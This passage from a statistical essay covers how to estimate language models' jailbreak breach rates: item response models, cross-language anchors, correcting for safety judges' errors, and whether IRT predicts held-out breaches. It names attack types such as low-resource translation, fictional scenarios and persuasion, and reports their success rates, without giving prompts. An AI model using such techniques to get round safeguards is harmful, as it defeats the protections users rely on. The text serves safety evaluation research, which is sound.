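Suppose we send a prompt with a = 1 once to each of 20 models with θ = 0, and all 20 refuse. The chance of this result is 87% if b = −5 and 99.9% if b = −10, so the data hardly distinguish the two values, even though the breach probability is 0.7% in the first case and 0.005% in the second. A prior on b keeps the estimate of b finite, but the estimate then depends on the prior's width. For the same 20 refusals, the most plausible b gives a breach probability of 4.0% under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard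 deviation 2, and 1.3% if the standard deviation is 4.

A hierarchical fit can estimate the standard deviation from the other prompts, which is better than guessing it. But this assumes that prompts without breaches belong to the same bell-shaped population as the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead removed these prompts, along with unanswered ones, which reduced the set from 5,255 to 5,067. In a study estimating each prompt's risk, removing prompts without breaches would skew the sample toward riskier ones.

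A prompt's estimated discrimination can also become infinite if the prompt divides the models perfectly, so that every model below some θ breaches and every model above it refuses. This *perfect separation* can easily happen when breaches are rare, because a single breach by the least robust model is enough. For example, models with θ = −1 and θ = 0 might breach on a prompt that models with θ = 1 and θ = 2 refuse. With b = 0.5, both a = 5 and a = 20 fit these responses well, but the predicted breach probability for the model at θ = 1 is 7.6% with a = 5 and 0.005% with a = 20.

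Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors to prevent this, but those priors also rule out negative discriminations. Using them means assuming that a more robust model is never more likely to breach on any prompt than a less robust one. This may be wrong for an encoded request that only the more capable models can read, if those models are also the more robust ones.

### Near-copies and related models

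Near-copies of a prompt can violate IRT's assumption of local independence. In the extreme case, where a model fails on all of them or none, ten copies give the same information about θ as one, but the standard error is calculated as if they were ten independent prompts. A standard error for θ based on the ten copies alone is then too small by a factor of √10, or about 3. Near-copies can also change what θ measures. If a benchmark has many versions of one fraud request, θ will partly measure how a model handles that request, and the copies will appear to have high discrimination because a model's results on them tend to match.

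A common check for local independence is Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic. The analyst subtracts the predicted probability from each score, then correlates the residuals for two prompts across models. If local independence holds, the correlation should be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found average values of 0.027 for pairs of prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 for pairs in different categories, far below the usual warning level of 0.2. Averages can hide a few pairs of near-copies, so an evaluator should also look at the largest values.

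Related models cause a similar problem. The likelihood treats each model as independent evidence about a prompt, but models from one developer may share training data and therefore weaknesses. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Two other entries in their list appeared to be the same model under different names.

The 61 configurations in the study by Zhang and colleagues came from only 16 base models, each at up to four sampling settings. Configurations of the same base model differed in θ by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for different base models with similar breach rates. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per base model, the ranking by θ barely changed, which is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the duplicates. The uncertainty estimates could still be wrong, because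 each prompt's difficulty is estimated from at most 16 base models. An analyst can account for the repeated base models by adding an effect for each combination of base model and prompt, shared by all configurations of that model.

### One response per model and prompt

The moment result also applies to the cells of an IRT table. With one response per cell, the randomness of responses cannot be separated from the interaction between model and prompt, so we cannot tell from the data which of Holland's two readings of a fitted probability is right. Among cells with a predicted breach probability of 10%, a tenth of the responses are breaches whether every cell has p = 0.1 or a tenth of the cells have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0.

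A second response per cell would distinguish a breach probability of 0.1 in every cell from a probability of 1 in a tenth of the cells and 0 in the rest. Both responses would be breaches in 1% of cells in the first case and 10% in the second. Without repeated responses, the interaction also distorts the fitted curves. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, a prompt with a true discrimination of 1 will appear to have one of about 0.65, because averaging over the interaction flattens the prompt's curve.

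Randomness in single responses can also hide a trait that models share. When Zhang and colleagues simulated models that differed in only one trait, a single dimension explained 24% of the variation in the results with one response per cell, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. An analyst with only one response per cell could wrongly conclude that robustness has many separate components.

Testing at temperature 0 reduces the randomness but does not remove it. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-collected responses from the same models, the typical model's scores changed on 2.8% of the prompts in one benchmark and 25% in another, partly because the second benchmark's scoring was very sensitive to small changes in wording. Even unlimited repeats determine only the probability of a *judged* breach. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that nothing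 certain can be learned about the true share of positives from repeated verdicts alone if there is no limit on how the judge's errors depend on each other.

### Anchors for comparing groups

Comparing groups, such as prompts in two languages, raises the problem of the zero point again. Suppose an evaluator translates four prompts from English into Swahili and tests the same models on both versions. The difficulty of the first three prompts rises by 1, and that of the fourth rises by 3. The analyst wants to divide each rise into a general effect of Swahili and an extra effect for the particular prompt. The data permit many divisions, including these two:

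| | Total rise | Division 1 | Division 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1–3 | 1 | general 1, extra 0 | general 3, extra −2 |
| Prompt 4 | 3 | general 1, extra 2 | general 3, extra 0 |

Both versions give the same breach probabilities. In the first, Prompt 4 is unusually dangerous in Swahili, and in the second, the other three prompts are unusually safe. The data determine that Prompt 4 rose by 2 more than the others, but not whether Prompt 4 or the others are unusual. Part of the rise could also be a loss of robustness that all the models share in Swahili, unless the analyst assumes that such changes average to zero.

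*Anchors* are prompts that the analyst assumes have no extra effect, so their rise is taken as the general rise. Choosing Prompts 1–3 as anchors gives the first division, and choosing Prompt 4 gives the second. Anchors can also link separate evaluations. If one laboratory tests old models on old prompts and another tests new models on new prompts, a lower breach rate at the second could mean that its models are safer or that its prompts are easier to resist. Prompts that both laboratories use would put the results on one scale, provided that those prompts are equally hard for both generations of models to resist.

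Analysts often choose anchors by searching the data for prompts whose difficulty changes least relative to the others. This works if most prompts have no extra effect, or if the extra effects roughly cancel out. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, this search did worse than choosing anchors at random when half the prompts had shifted in the same direction. Native speakers can provide evidence that does not depend on the models' responses by checking that candidate anchors mean the same in both languages.

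## What if the judge makes mistakes?

Repeated attempts show how often the judge reports a breach, which can be far from how often the model really complied.

Let p now stand for the probability of a true breach, as a careful human reader would decide it, and q for the probability that the judge reports one. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of true breaches that it reports. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly reports as breaches. A reported breach is either a true breach that the judge caught, with probability TPR · p, or a safe response that it misread, with probability FPR · (1 − p). Adding the two gives

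q = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that one judge can make two equally safe models look different. In their example, both models truly breach on half of all attempts, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the expected attack success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Equal accuracy doesn't make the rates comparable, because misses lower the rate and false positives raise it.

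Judges are more reliable on some models than on others. In *MultiBreak* (2026), human raters agreed with the judge Llama Guard on 93% of responses from Llama 3.1-8B, but on only 77% to 79% of responses from four other models. The gap was much larger after correcting for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.83 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.12 for Qwen3-8B.

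### Why small probabilities suffer most

If a prompt's true breach probability is p = 0.001 and a very good judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, the probability of a reported breach is q = 0.0009 + 0.00999, or about 0.011, eleven times the true value. Only 8% of the reported breaches are real. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one reported breach is about 67%, while the chance of a true one is 9.5%. Even a prompt that never breaches would have a 63% chance of at least one reported breach in 100 attempts, provided the judge's errors are independent.

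For a prompt with p = 0.5, the same judge gives q = 0.455, a modest error. The false positive term dominates only when nearly all responses are safe, as they are for most prompts on a well-defended model. Misses matter much less for those prompts. Lowering the TPR from 0.9 to 0.5 changes q for the rare breach only from 0.0109 to 0.0105.

### How far apart judges can be

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests, so each attack had 150 chances to succeed. The phrase list, the classifier and the model judge gave very different success rates:

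| Attack | Phrase list | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to the phrase list and the classifier, but the worst according to the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so the phrase list counts them as breaches.

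The classifier found more breaches than the model judge for translation but fewer for the other two attacks in the table, so no judge was consistently the strictest. Some of the disagreement may come from how responses were selected. When an attack produced several responses, it counted as a success under the phrase list if any of them passed, whereas the classifier judged only the one that a separate scoring model picked.

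The gap also appeared in the earlier experiment with 100 responses to each unaltered request, where the phrase list's rate of 100% was twice the model judge's. A rate of 100% can occur without any real breaches. A phrase list that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses as breaches would report at least one breach in 100 attempts for 99.4% of requests that produce only safe responses.

An evaluator needs human labels because disagreement between judges does not show which one is wrong. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 responses from HarmBench. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models given a short written instruction. *Precision* is the share of reported breaches that are real, and *recall* is another name for the TPR.

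| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

Judging by these figures, about 45% of the responses were truly harmful. The classifier moderately overestimates this share, while two of the general models miss most of the harmful responses. Gao did not tune the general models' instructions or use a large commercial model, so the results are a poor guide to the best model judges. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a GPT-4 judge had an FPR of 4.8% on 100 responses with human labels, compared with 53.2% for a list of phrases. Each missed 13.2% of the breaches.

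### Correcting the average

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for p removes the bias:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for failure rates and notes that it assumes the judge is better than random guessing (TPR > FPR).

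The correction works well for common breaches and badly for rare ones. In the example with q = 0.0109, suppose the evaluator estimated the FPR from 500 safe responses, and the judge wrongly flagged five of them as breaches. The estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, so the corrected p could be anything from 0 to 0.7%. To reduce the FPR's standard error to 0.05 percentage points, half the true p, the evaluator would need about 40,000 labelled safe responses.

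A small difference between TPR and FPR also makes the correction unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. For Gao's weakest judge the difference is about 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in q becomes about 19 points in p. *ScopeBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, includes the uncorrected rate in its main result and reports the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis. This seems wise when the judge's error rates come from a small pilot.

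If a judge has low recall, a reported breach rate of zero does not show that the true rate is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that human labels are needed to bound the true rate from such a result. If Gao's weakest judge reported no breaches in 100 responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 60%.

For judges that report too many breaches, Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, whose precision is 0.84, this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision depends on how common breaches are, so the same figure doesn't carry over to a safer model. On a model with a true rate of 2%, the classifier would report about 18%, and multiplying by 0.84 would give 15%.

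*Prediction-powered inference* needs neither error rate. The evaluator has humans label a random sample of the responses, then subtracts the human average from the judge's average on that sample. Subtracting this difference from the judge's overall rate gives an unbiased estimate, whatever kind of errors the judge makes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this estimate is also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate when both use the same labels. A refined version, which gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, is even more precise.

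In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models and used the judge WildGuard to score 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. WildGuard classified an average of 52.8% of responses as breaches. In a labelled sample of about 400 responses, it classified 54.9% as breaches and human annotators classified 29.7%, a difference of 25.2 points. Subtracting this difference from 52.8% gives a corrected rate of 27.6%. Chang and colleagues instead multiplied the WildGuard rate by the judge's precision, separately for each of two prompt sources, and obtained 27.8%.

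### Human labels inside the hierarchical model

These corrections estimate an average over prompts. For individual prompts, the analyst can put the judge's errors into the beta-binomial model:

k_i ~ Binomial(n, TPR · p_i + FPR · (1 − p_i)), with p_i ~ Beta(α, β)

Here k_i is the number of *reported* breaches. If a random sample of responses with human labels contains m₁ true breaches and m₀ safe responses, the numbers that the judge reported as breaches add two more lines:

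x₁ ~ Binomial(m₁, TPR) and x₀ ~ Binomial(m₀, FPR)

The software estimates the judge's error rates and the breach probabilities together, so uncertainty about the judge widens the interval for every prompt. The labels can change the estimates considerably. With the earlier Beta(0.4, 4) population and a perfect judge, one breach in ten attempts gave an estimated p of 9.7%. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates in Gao's data, including an FPR of about 0.16, the estimate falls to 4.0%, little more than the 2.8% for a prompt with no reported breaches.

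*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) develops a model of this kind for disease testing and also lets the error rates vary between experiments. This variation can matter more than sampling error. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) reanalysed a survey in which 1.5% of people tested positive. The original 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. The new interval was wider, at 0.3% to 2.4%, mainly because the test's error rates might differ between laboratories. An evaluator who validates a judge on one language model and uses it on another has the same problem, because the judge's error rates may differ between the two models.

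When breaches are rare, a random sample for labelling contains hardly any. It is more efficient to label most of the reported breaches and a smaller share of the other responses, then weight the labels to correct for the unequal sampling. In 10,000 attempts at p = 0.001, the judge from the first example would report about 109 breaches, of which about nine would be real.

Responses that the judge passed as safe still need checking. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) labelled 500 responses by hand from a run of four million that two judges had scored. Of the 96 labelled responses that both judges had passed as safe, three were harmful. Responses that both judges passed made up over 95% of the run, so if the sample is representative, the judges together missed about four times as many harmful responses as they caught.

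A second automatic judge is cheaper than human labels but can't really replace them. According to *Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019), estimating a disease test's error rates without a reference standard requires at least two independent results per person. Two judges are unlikely to be independent in this sense, because an incoherent or evasive response can mislead both.

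Human verdicts also vary. In a separate set of labels for four of the models, Chang and colleagues' two annotators disagreed 152 times over whether a response was a refusal or a harmless form of compliance, and one of them chose refusal in 145 of those cases. The evaluator has to define a breach before anyone can measure the judge's errors.

### Floors and judge effects in IRT

In the 2PL, the true breach probability falls towards zero as robustness θ rises. Inserting it into the judge-error formula gives

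q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · (1 − σ(a(θ − b)))

The curve now has a lower asymptote at FPR and an upper one at TPR. Exam researchers use a similar formula, the three-parameter logistic model, because even the weakest student can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

An analyst who finds such a floor cannot tell its cause from the scores alone. Suppose the judge reports a breach in 2% of attempts on a certain prompt, even for the most robust models. These models may really comply 2% of the time, or they may always refuse and the judge may misread 2% of the refusals. Both explanations give q = 0.02 and predict the same counts for any number of attempts, models and prompts, so the difference is not identifiable. Reading 20 of the reported breaches would probably show which explanation is right, because nearly all would be real in the first case and none in the second.

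The height of the floor is hard to estimate. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains that the asymptote in the three-parameter model describes an infinitely weak student, so its value is always an extrapolation. For jailbreaks, the asymptote describes an infinitely robust model, and only the few most robust models in the study provide much evidence about the floor.

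Another approach adds the judge to the Rasch model. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes, includes the severity of the rater. For a judge r with severity s_r, it becomes

log-odds(safe verdict) = θ − b − s_r

When θ − b = 3, a judge of severity 0 reports a breach 5% of the time and a judge of severity 2 reports one 27% of the time. If several judges score the same responses, we can estimate the differences in severity between them. We can't tell from these scores which judge is right, because adding the same constant to every severity and every θ leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Including human raters and setting their severity to zero lets us measure the other judges' severity relative to theirs.

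Nguyen and colleagues found that their classifier was more severe than the model judge on translation attacks and more lenient on fictional scenarios. One severity per judge would not describe this pattern, so the item response model would need a separate severity for each combination of judge and attack.

### Errors that vary from prompt to prompt

If a judge has the same TPR and FPR on every prompt, q rises linearly with p, so the judge's errors don't change the order of the prompts or the correlations between models' breach probabilities. Ratios between rates also stay roughly the same if the judge has almost no false positives. For example, if such a judge misses half of all breaches, true rates of 2% and 4% become about 1% and 2%. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) uses the argument about ratios to justify reporting odds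 ratios instead of rates.

Judge errors can put prompts in the wrong order if the error rates depend on the prompt. Suppose Prompt A has a breach probability of 0.02 and the judge makes no mistakes on it, while Prompt B has a breach probability of 0 but the judge marks 5% of its safe responses as breaches. B appears more than twice as risky as A, and extra attempts only make the wrong order look more certain. Correcting both prompts with the average false positive rate of 2.5% makes the comparison worse, because the estimate for A drops to zero while B's is still about 2.6%. A hierarchical model would treat the differences in judge error as real variation between prompts. If the judge misreads B's responses from every language model, IRT would assign B a high difficulty.

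Biroli sent 400 harmful prompts to Qwen2.5-3B, each in 10,000 randomly perturbed versions, and scored the responses with Granite Guardian, a safety classifier. On a separate set of responses to the same prompts, a model that assumed the same false positive rate for every prompt estimated that rate at 0.3%, using only the counts and an assumed population shape. Human labels then showed that the errors were far from uniform across prompts. On the 20 prompts that seemed hardest to breach, only 2 of the 97 labelled responses that only Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful, and its false positives made up about 1.4% of all responses. The judged breach rate on these prompts was almost entirely error, and these are the prompts that determine how the attack success rate grows over thousands of attempts.

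The natural remedy is to give each prompt its own FPR, drawn from a population whose spread the model also estimates. This requires labels from many prompts. Chang and colleagues had at most two labels per prompt, so they corrected only by prompt source. The labelled set for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) contains 859 responses from 12 systems under 10 attacks, but they come from only 15 original prompts. It can show how the judge's errors differ between systems or attacks, but little about how they differ between prompts. One or two labels on each of several hundred prompts would be more useful for that purpose, with extra labels for any prompt the evaluator plans to report as dangerous.

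## Does item response theory predict breaches better than simple averages?

A fitted IRT model gives a breach probability for every language model and prompt, but so does a plain average, such as how often other models' responses to the same prompt were breaches. The extra assumptions of IRT are worthwhile only if it predicts new responses better than such averages. Zhang and colleagues tested this on multilingual safety data that included repeated responses to every prompt.

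### The study and its model

The 3,150 prompts are the 315 harmful requests from the MultiJail benchmark, each in English and nine other languages. The 61 model configurations came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 judged each configuration's ten responses to each prompt, and a refusal that still gave away some useful detail counted as a breach. Breach rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations.

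As a reminder, their model adds three language terms to the 2PL:

P(safe) = σ(a_j[(θ_m + δ_mL) − (b_j + γ_L + τ_jL)])

With a_j = 2, θ_m = 1 and b_j = −0.5, the breach probability is 4.7% in English, where the language terms are zero. In Swahili, prompts might be harder in general (γ_L = 0.3) and this model slightly less robust (δ_mL = −0.2), which would raise the probability to 12%. If this prompt also has a prompt-by-language gap of τ_jL = 1, the probability rises to 50%.

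The term δ_mL is necessary because a single effect per language could not describe how differently languages affect models. The eight non-reasoning configurations of xAI's Grok breached in 35.4% of attempts in English and 18.8% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

The model has about 4,100 parameters, and 2,835 of them are gaps, one for each prompt in each language other than English. To find anchors that separate the gaps from the general language effect, Zhang and colleagues first discarded prompts with a safe response rate below 5% or above 95%. They then fitted separate 2PL curves in each language and kept the 40 prompts whose curves differed least from the English ones. The gaps of these 40 prompts have a very narrow prior around zero.

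The other gaps have a *horseshoe* prior, which allows a few large values among many small ones. The software version of the model, AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.multifacet_twopl* (2026), uses a Cauchy distribution for a similar purpose. A Cauchy distribution with half its probability between −0.2 and 0.2 has a 6% chance of producing a value beyond ±2. A normal distribution with half its probability in that same range would almost never produce one.

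Zhang and colleagues checked the anchor search on simulated data where they knew which prompts had gaps. When a quarter of the prompts had gaps of realistic size and direction, 9% of the chosen anchors had a gap, compared with 25% of anchors chosen at random. When half the prompts had gaps, the figures were 27% and 50%. The search therefore helps, but some of the 40 anchors probably have gaps.

### Predicting held-out responses

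Zhang and colleagues tested the model's predictions on data they had not used to fit it. They held out a random 20% of the observations, then one language at a time, then one model family at a time.

They measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen breach from the held-out data a higher breach probability than a randomly chosen safe response from the same data, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

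| Predictor | Random 20% held out | One language held out | One family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average per language | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Average per configuration | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Average per configuration and language | 0.711 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Average per prompt and language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| IRT without the gaps τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
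| Full IRT model | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |

On random held-out data, the full model beats the best average, 0.939 to 0.894. Without the gaps, IRT falls slightly below the prompt-and-language average, with 0.887 in the table, or 0.888 against 0.896 when Zhang and colleagues pooled the five test rounds. The average has a separate value for each of the 3,150 prompt versions but ignores which model is responding. IRT without the gaps accounts for the responding model but assumes that translation into a given language makes every prompt harder by the same amount. The full model accounts for both the responding model and differences in how translation affects each prompt.

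The result for held-out languages is less impressive than it looks. An average that depends on language has no data for a held-out language, so it gives every response the same prediction and automatically scores 0.5. IRT's 0.875 shows that difficulty and robustness carry over between languages, but a prompt's average over the other nine languages would also carry over. Zhang and colleagues did not include that average among their baselines, but it would probably do well, because the prompt-and-language average reached 0.863 on a new model family without any information about its models.

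Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) included a per-question average in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, a study of 172 language models on 22 benchmark datasets, most of them about capabilities. Their Rasch model reached an AUC of 0.83 on held-out responses, and they concluded that much of its predictive power came from differences between questions rather than between language models. In another test, they estimated a language model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. The Rasch model had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for the language model's average score. But the average can only reach 0.5 in this test, because it gives all 50 new questions the same probability.

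When Zhang and colleagues held out a whole model family, the prompt-and-language average beat the full IRT model, 0.863 to 0.834. They explain that IRT had no responses from which to estimate the new family's robustness, but the average had none either, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that the 2PL ranks prompts differently at different values of θ, so a poor guess at θ can put them in the wrong order. Evaluators would usually have at least a few responses from a new model, so a more realistic test would give IRT 10 or 20 of them before it makes predictions.

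It is also unclear whether the discriminations improve the predictions. Zhang and colleagues chose the 2PL over the Rasch model because it had a better AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. But they computed the AIC on the data used for fitting, and the AIC treats all responses as independent. Truong and colleagues compared the two models on held-out responses and found no advantage for the 2PL, probably because they had too few language models to estimate the discriminations well. Zhang and colleagues also had few, with only 16 base models.

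### Why a good ranking is not a good estimate of p

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If we divided every predicted breach probability by 100, the AUC would still be 0.939. But a prompt predicted at 0.02 would drop to 0.0002, and its predicted chance of at least one breach in 100 attempts would fall from 87% to 2%.

Medical statisticians therefore distinguish ranking patients by risk from calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example that 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% should experience the event. The paper *Calibration* says this property is often overlooked. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models for predicting deep vein thrombosis with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. Despite the similar AUCs,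 one model overestimated and another underestimated the risk in parts of the range, and predictions for individual patients varied widely.

The AUC also depends on how much the true probabilities differ. If every prompt has p = 0.02, even a perfect predictor of p has an AUC of 0.5, because all its predictions are tied. Its AUC would be 1 if every p were 0 or 1. A high AUC on jailbreak data may therefore partly reflect large differences between prompts, which make most comparisons easy. It shows little about whether the predictor can distinguish p = 0.001 from p = 0.01.

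### Calibration

Zhang and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities with observed rates. On random held-out data, the full model's calibration curve was closer to the ideal diagonal than those of the other predictors they plotted. In a separate check, which they do not describe as using held-out data, predicted and observed probabilities of a safe response had a correlation of 0.804 and a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.136.

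A correlation of 0.804 means the predictions account for about 65% of the variance in the observed rates. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the observed rates. If each rate comes from the ten responses in a single cell, and the average breach rate is about 9%, chance contributes an error of at most 0.09. Removing this still leaves an error of about 0.10, slightly more than the average breach probability. The error is probably much smaller for prompts that a model nearly always refuses and larger for the rest.

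Part of the error probably comes from particular models responding unusually to particular prompts, which the formula leaves out. With ten responses per cell, an analyst could add the interaction term e_mj and measure how much the error falls.

Spagliardi and colleagues report a much lower RMSE, at most 0.04, for 2PL models on six safety benchmarks. They compared each prompt's predicted and observed safety scores, averaged over all the models that received it. Errors for individual models can cancel out in these averages, so the two RMSE values are not comparable. A low error per prompt is also easy to achieve on the data used for fitting, where predicting each prompt's plain average gives an error of zero.

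Squared error is a weak test of predictions for rare breaches. Suppose a prompt has p = 0.02 and a predictor gives 0.0002. The expected squared error on a single 0-or-1 score is 0.0200, barely more than the 0.0196 for a correct prediction. The *log score*, the average of −log(probability assigned to what happened), is 0.17 for the wrong prediction and 0.10 for the correct one. An evaluator who cares about repeated attempts should report the log score, or at least check calibration separately among prompts with very low predictions.

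The AIMS Foundations software tends to underestimate rare breaches because it inserts the posterior mean of every parameter into the formula. It returns one probability per cell, without an interval. If the log-odds of a safe response have a posterior mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, inserting the mean gives a breach probability of 1.8%, while averaging the breach probability over the whole posterior gives 2.8%. An analyst who wants a posterior for each prompt should calculate p for every posterior draw and keep all the results.

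### Stable estimates

The parameter estimates are stable. When Zhang and colleagues fitted each half of the data separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.995 for robustness, 0.985 for difficulty and 0.904 for the gaps. The gaps are less stable because each one depends on a single prompt in a single language.

A stable estimate can still be wrong if the same error affects both halves of the data. The largest gaps in the study, 8.6 in Swahili and 8.2 in Bengali, are for a request about hot-wiring a car. A native speaker found that the Bengali version asks how to warm up a car. This mistranslation is in both halves of the data, so the model estimates the gap consistently. A high breach probability for this version could mean that models answer a harmless question and the judge counts the answer as a breach.

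The judge, GPT-5.2, is another shared source of error. On 300 responses, it agreed with one human evaluator on 93.2% of verdicts and with the other on 96.6%. This is good agreement, but the 3% to 7% disagreement is about as large as the breach rates of the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configurations (2.3% to 6.6%). A method that accurately predicts GPT-5.2's verdicts may therefore not accurately predict true breaches.

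The gaps also depend on using English as the reference language. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference and listed the 100 largest gaps each time. On average, two such lists shared about 55 gaps. They would share 3 or 4 by chance, so the lists are informative, but a prompt's place on one of them isn't a fixed property of the prompt.

### Sixty-one configurations of sixteen models

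The random test is easier than it looks because most of the 16 base models appear at four sampling settings. If the test holds out 20% of the cells at random, there is a 99% chance that the same prompt and language remain in the training data for at least one of the model's other three settings. If it holds out single responses instead, most of the ten responses in the same cell usually remain in the training data too.

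This suggests a much stronger simple average than any in the table, namely the breach rate of the same base model on the same prompt in the same language, calculated from its remaining responses. For Grok on one Bengali prompt, that could mean averaging about 30 responses. This average would include the quirks that IRT leaves out. Zhang and colleagues did not test it, so their results do not show that IRT predicts breaches better than this average would.

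The most important test for per-prompt probabilities would use five responses from each cell to predict the other five. It could compare the cell's raw rate, the beta-binomial estimate, the full IRT model and an IRT model with an interaction term. With one or two responses per cell, IRT would probably predict better than the raw rate, but it would probably lose this advantage as responses are added unless it includes the interaction. Zhang and colleagues have published their responses, so other researchers could run this comparison without collecting new data.

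The 61 configurations provide less evidence about new models than their number suggests. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out that repeated queries to one model reduce noise but do not create additional independent respondents. The precision of difficulty estimates depends mainly on the number of distinct models. Of the three tests, only holding out a whole family keeps all settings of a base model out of the training data, and in that test the plain average predicted best. That result is uncertain because there are only five families, two of which have only one or two base models.

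### Predicting a new model from similar ones

IRT summarises each language model by its robustness, but two models with the same robustness may fail on different prompts. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, use the text of responses to find models that behave alike. They send the same few prompts to a new model and to models with known attack success rates, and convert each response into an embedding. The distance between two models is the typical difference between their embeddings for the same prompts. The method then places all the models on an eight-dimensional map and predicts the new model's overall attack success rate from its position.

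Helm and colleagues tested this on 79 models and 2,622 prompts. They repeatedly chose 50 models at random to treat as known and treated the other 29 as new. With five prompts per new model, a Rasch model predicted the overall rate with an average error of 12.5 percentage points. Combining the map, the Rasch model and the rate observed on the five prompts reduced the error to 10.8 points. With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model alone was more accurate than the map alone. With 50 prompts, adding the map to the observed rate improved the prediction by only 0.3 points.

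Similarity between models is therefore useful mainly when the evaluator has very few responses. These errors were measured with a judge that looks for refusal phrases, but a model judge led to similar conclusions. Random splits also make the task easier, because the collection includes several versions of some models, such as GPT-4o, so a "new" model may closely resemble a known one.

The method predicts one average per model and does not estimate p for single prompts. We could extend it by averaging the nearest models' breach rates on a particular prompt, which might capture weaknesses that a single robustness value misses. Helm and colleagues collected only one response per model and prompt, so we could use their data to test whether this extension predicts individual verdicts, but not how well it estimates each p.

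### Predicting difficulty from the prompt's text

A new prompt presents the opposite problem, since no model has responded to it yet. Truong and colleagues propose *amortized calibration*, which predicts a question's difficulty from its text ("calibration" is the psychometric term for estimating item parameters). They use Llama-3-8B to convert each question into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, then fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the embedding. One version fits a separate formula for each dataset. Another fits a single formula for all 22 datasets and adds a short description of the dataset to each question.

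On both the training and test data, the Rasch model with predicted difficulties had AUCs close to those of the ordinary Rasch model, which estimates each difficulty from responses. The results were similar with embeddings from a different model. The datasets included the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, so the approach is not limited to exam questions. However, AUC measures only how well the predicted difficulties rank responses.

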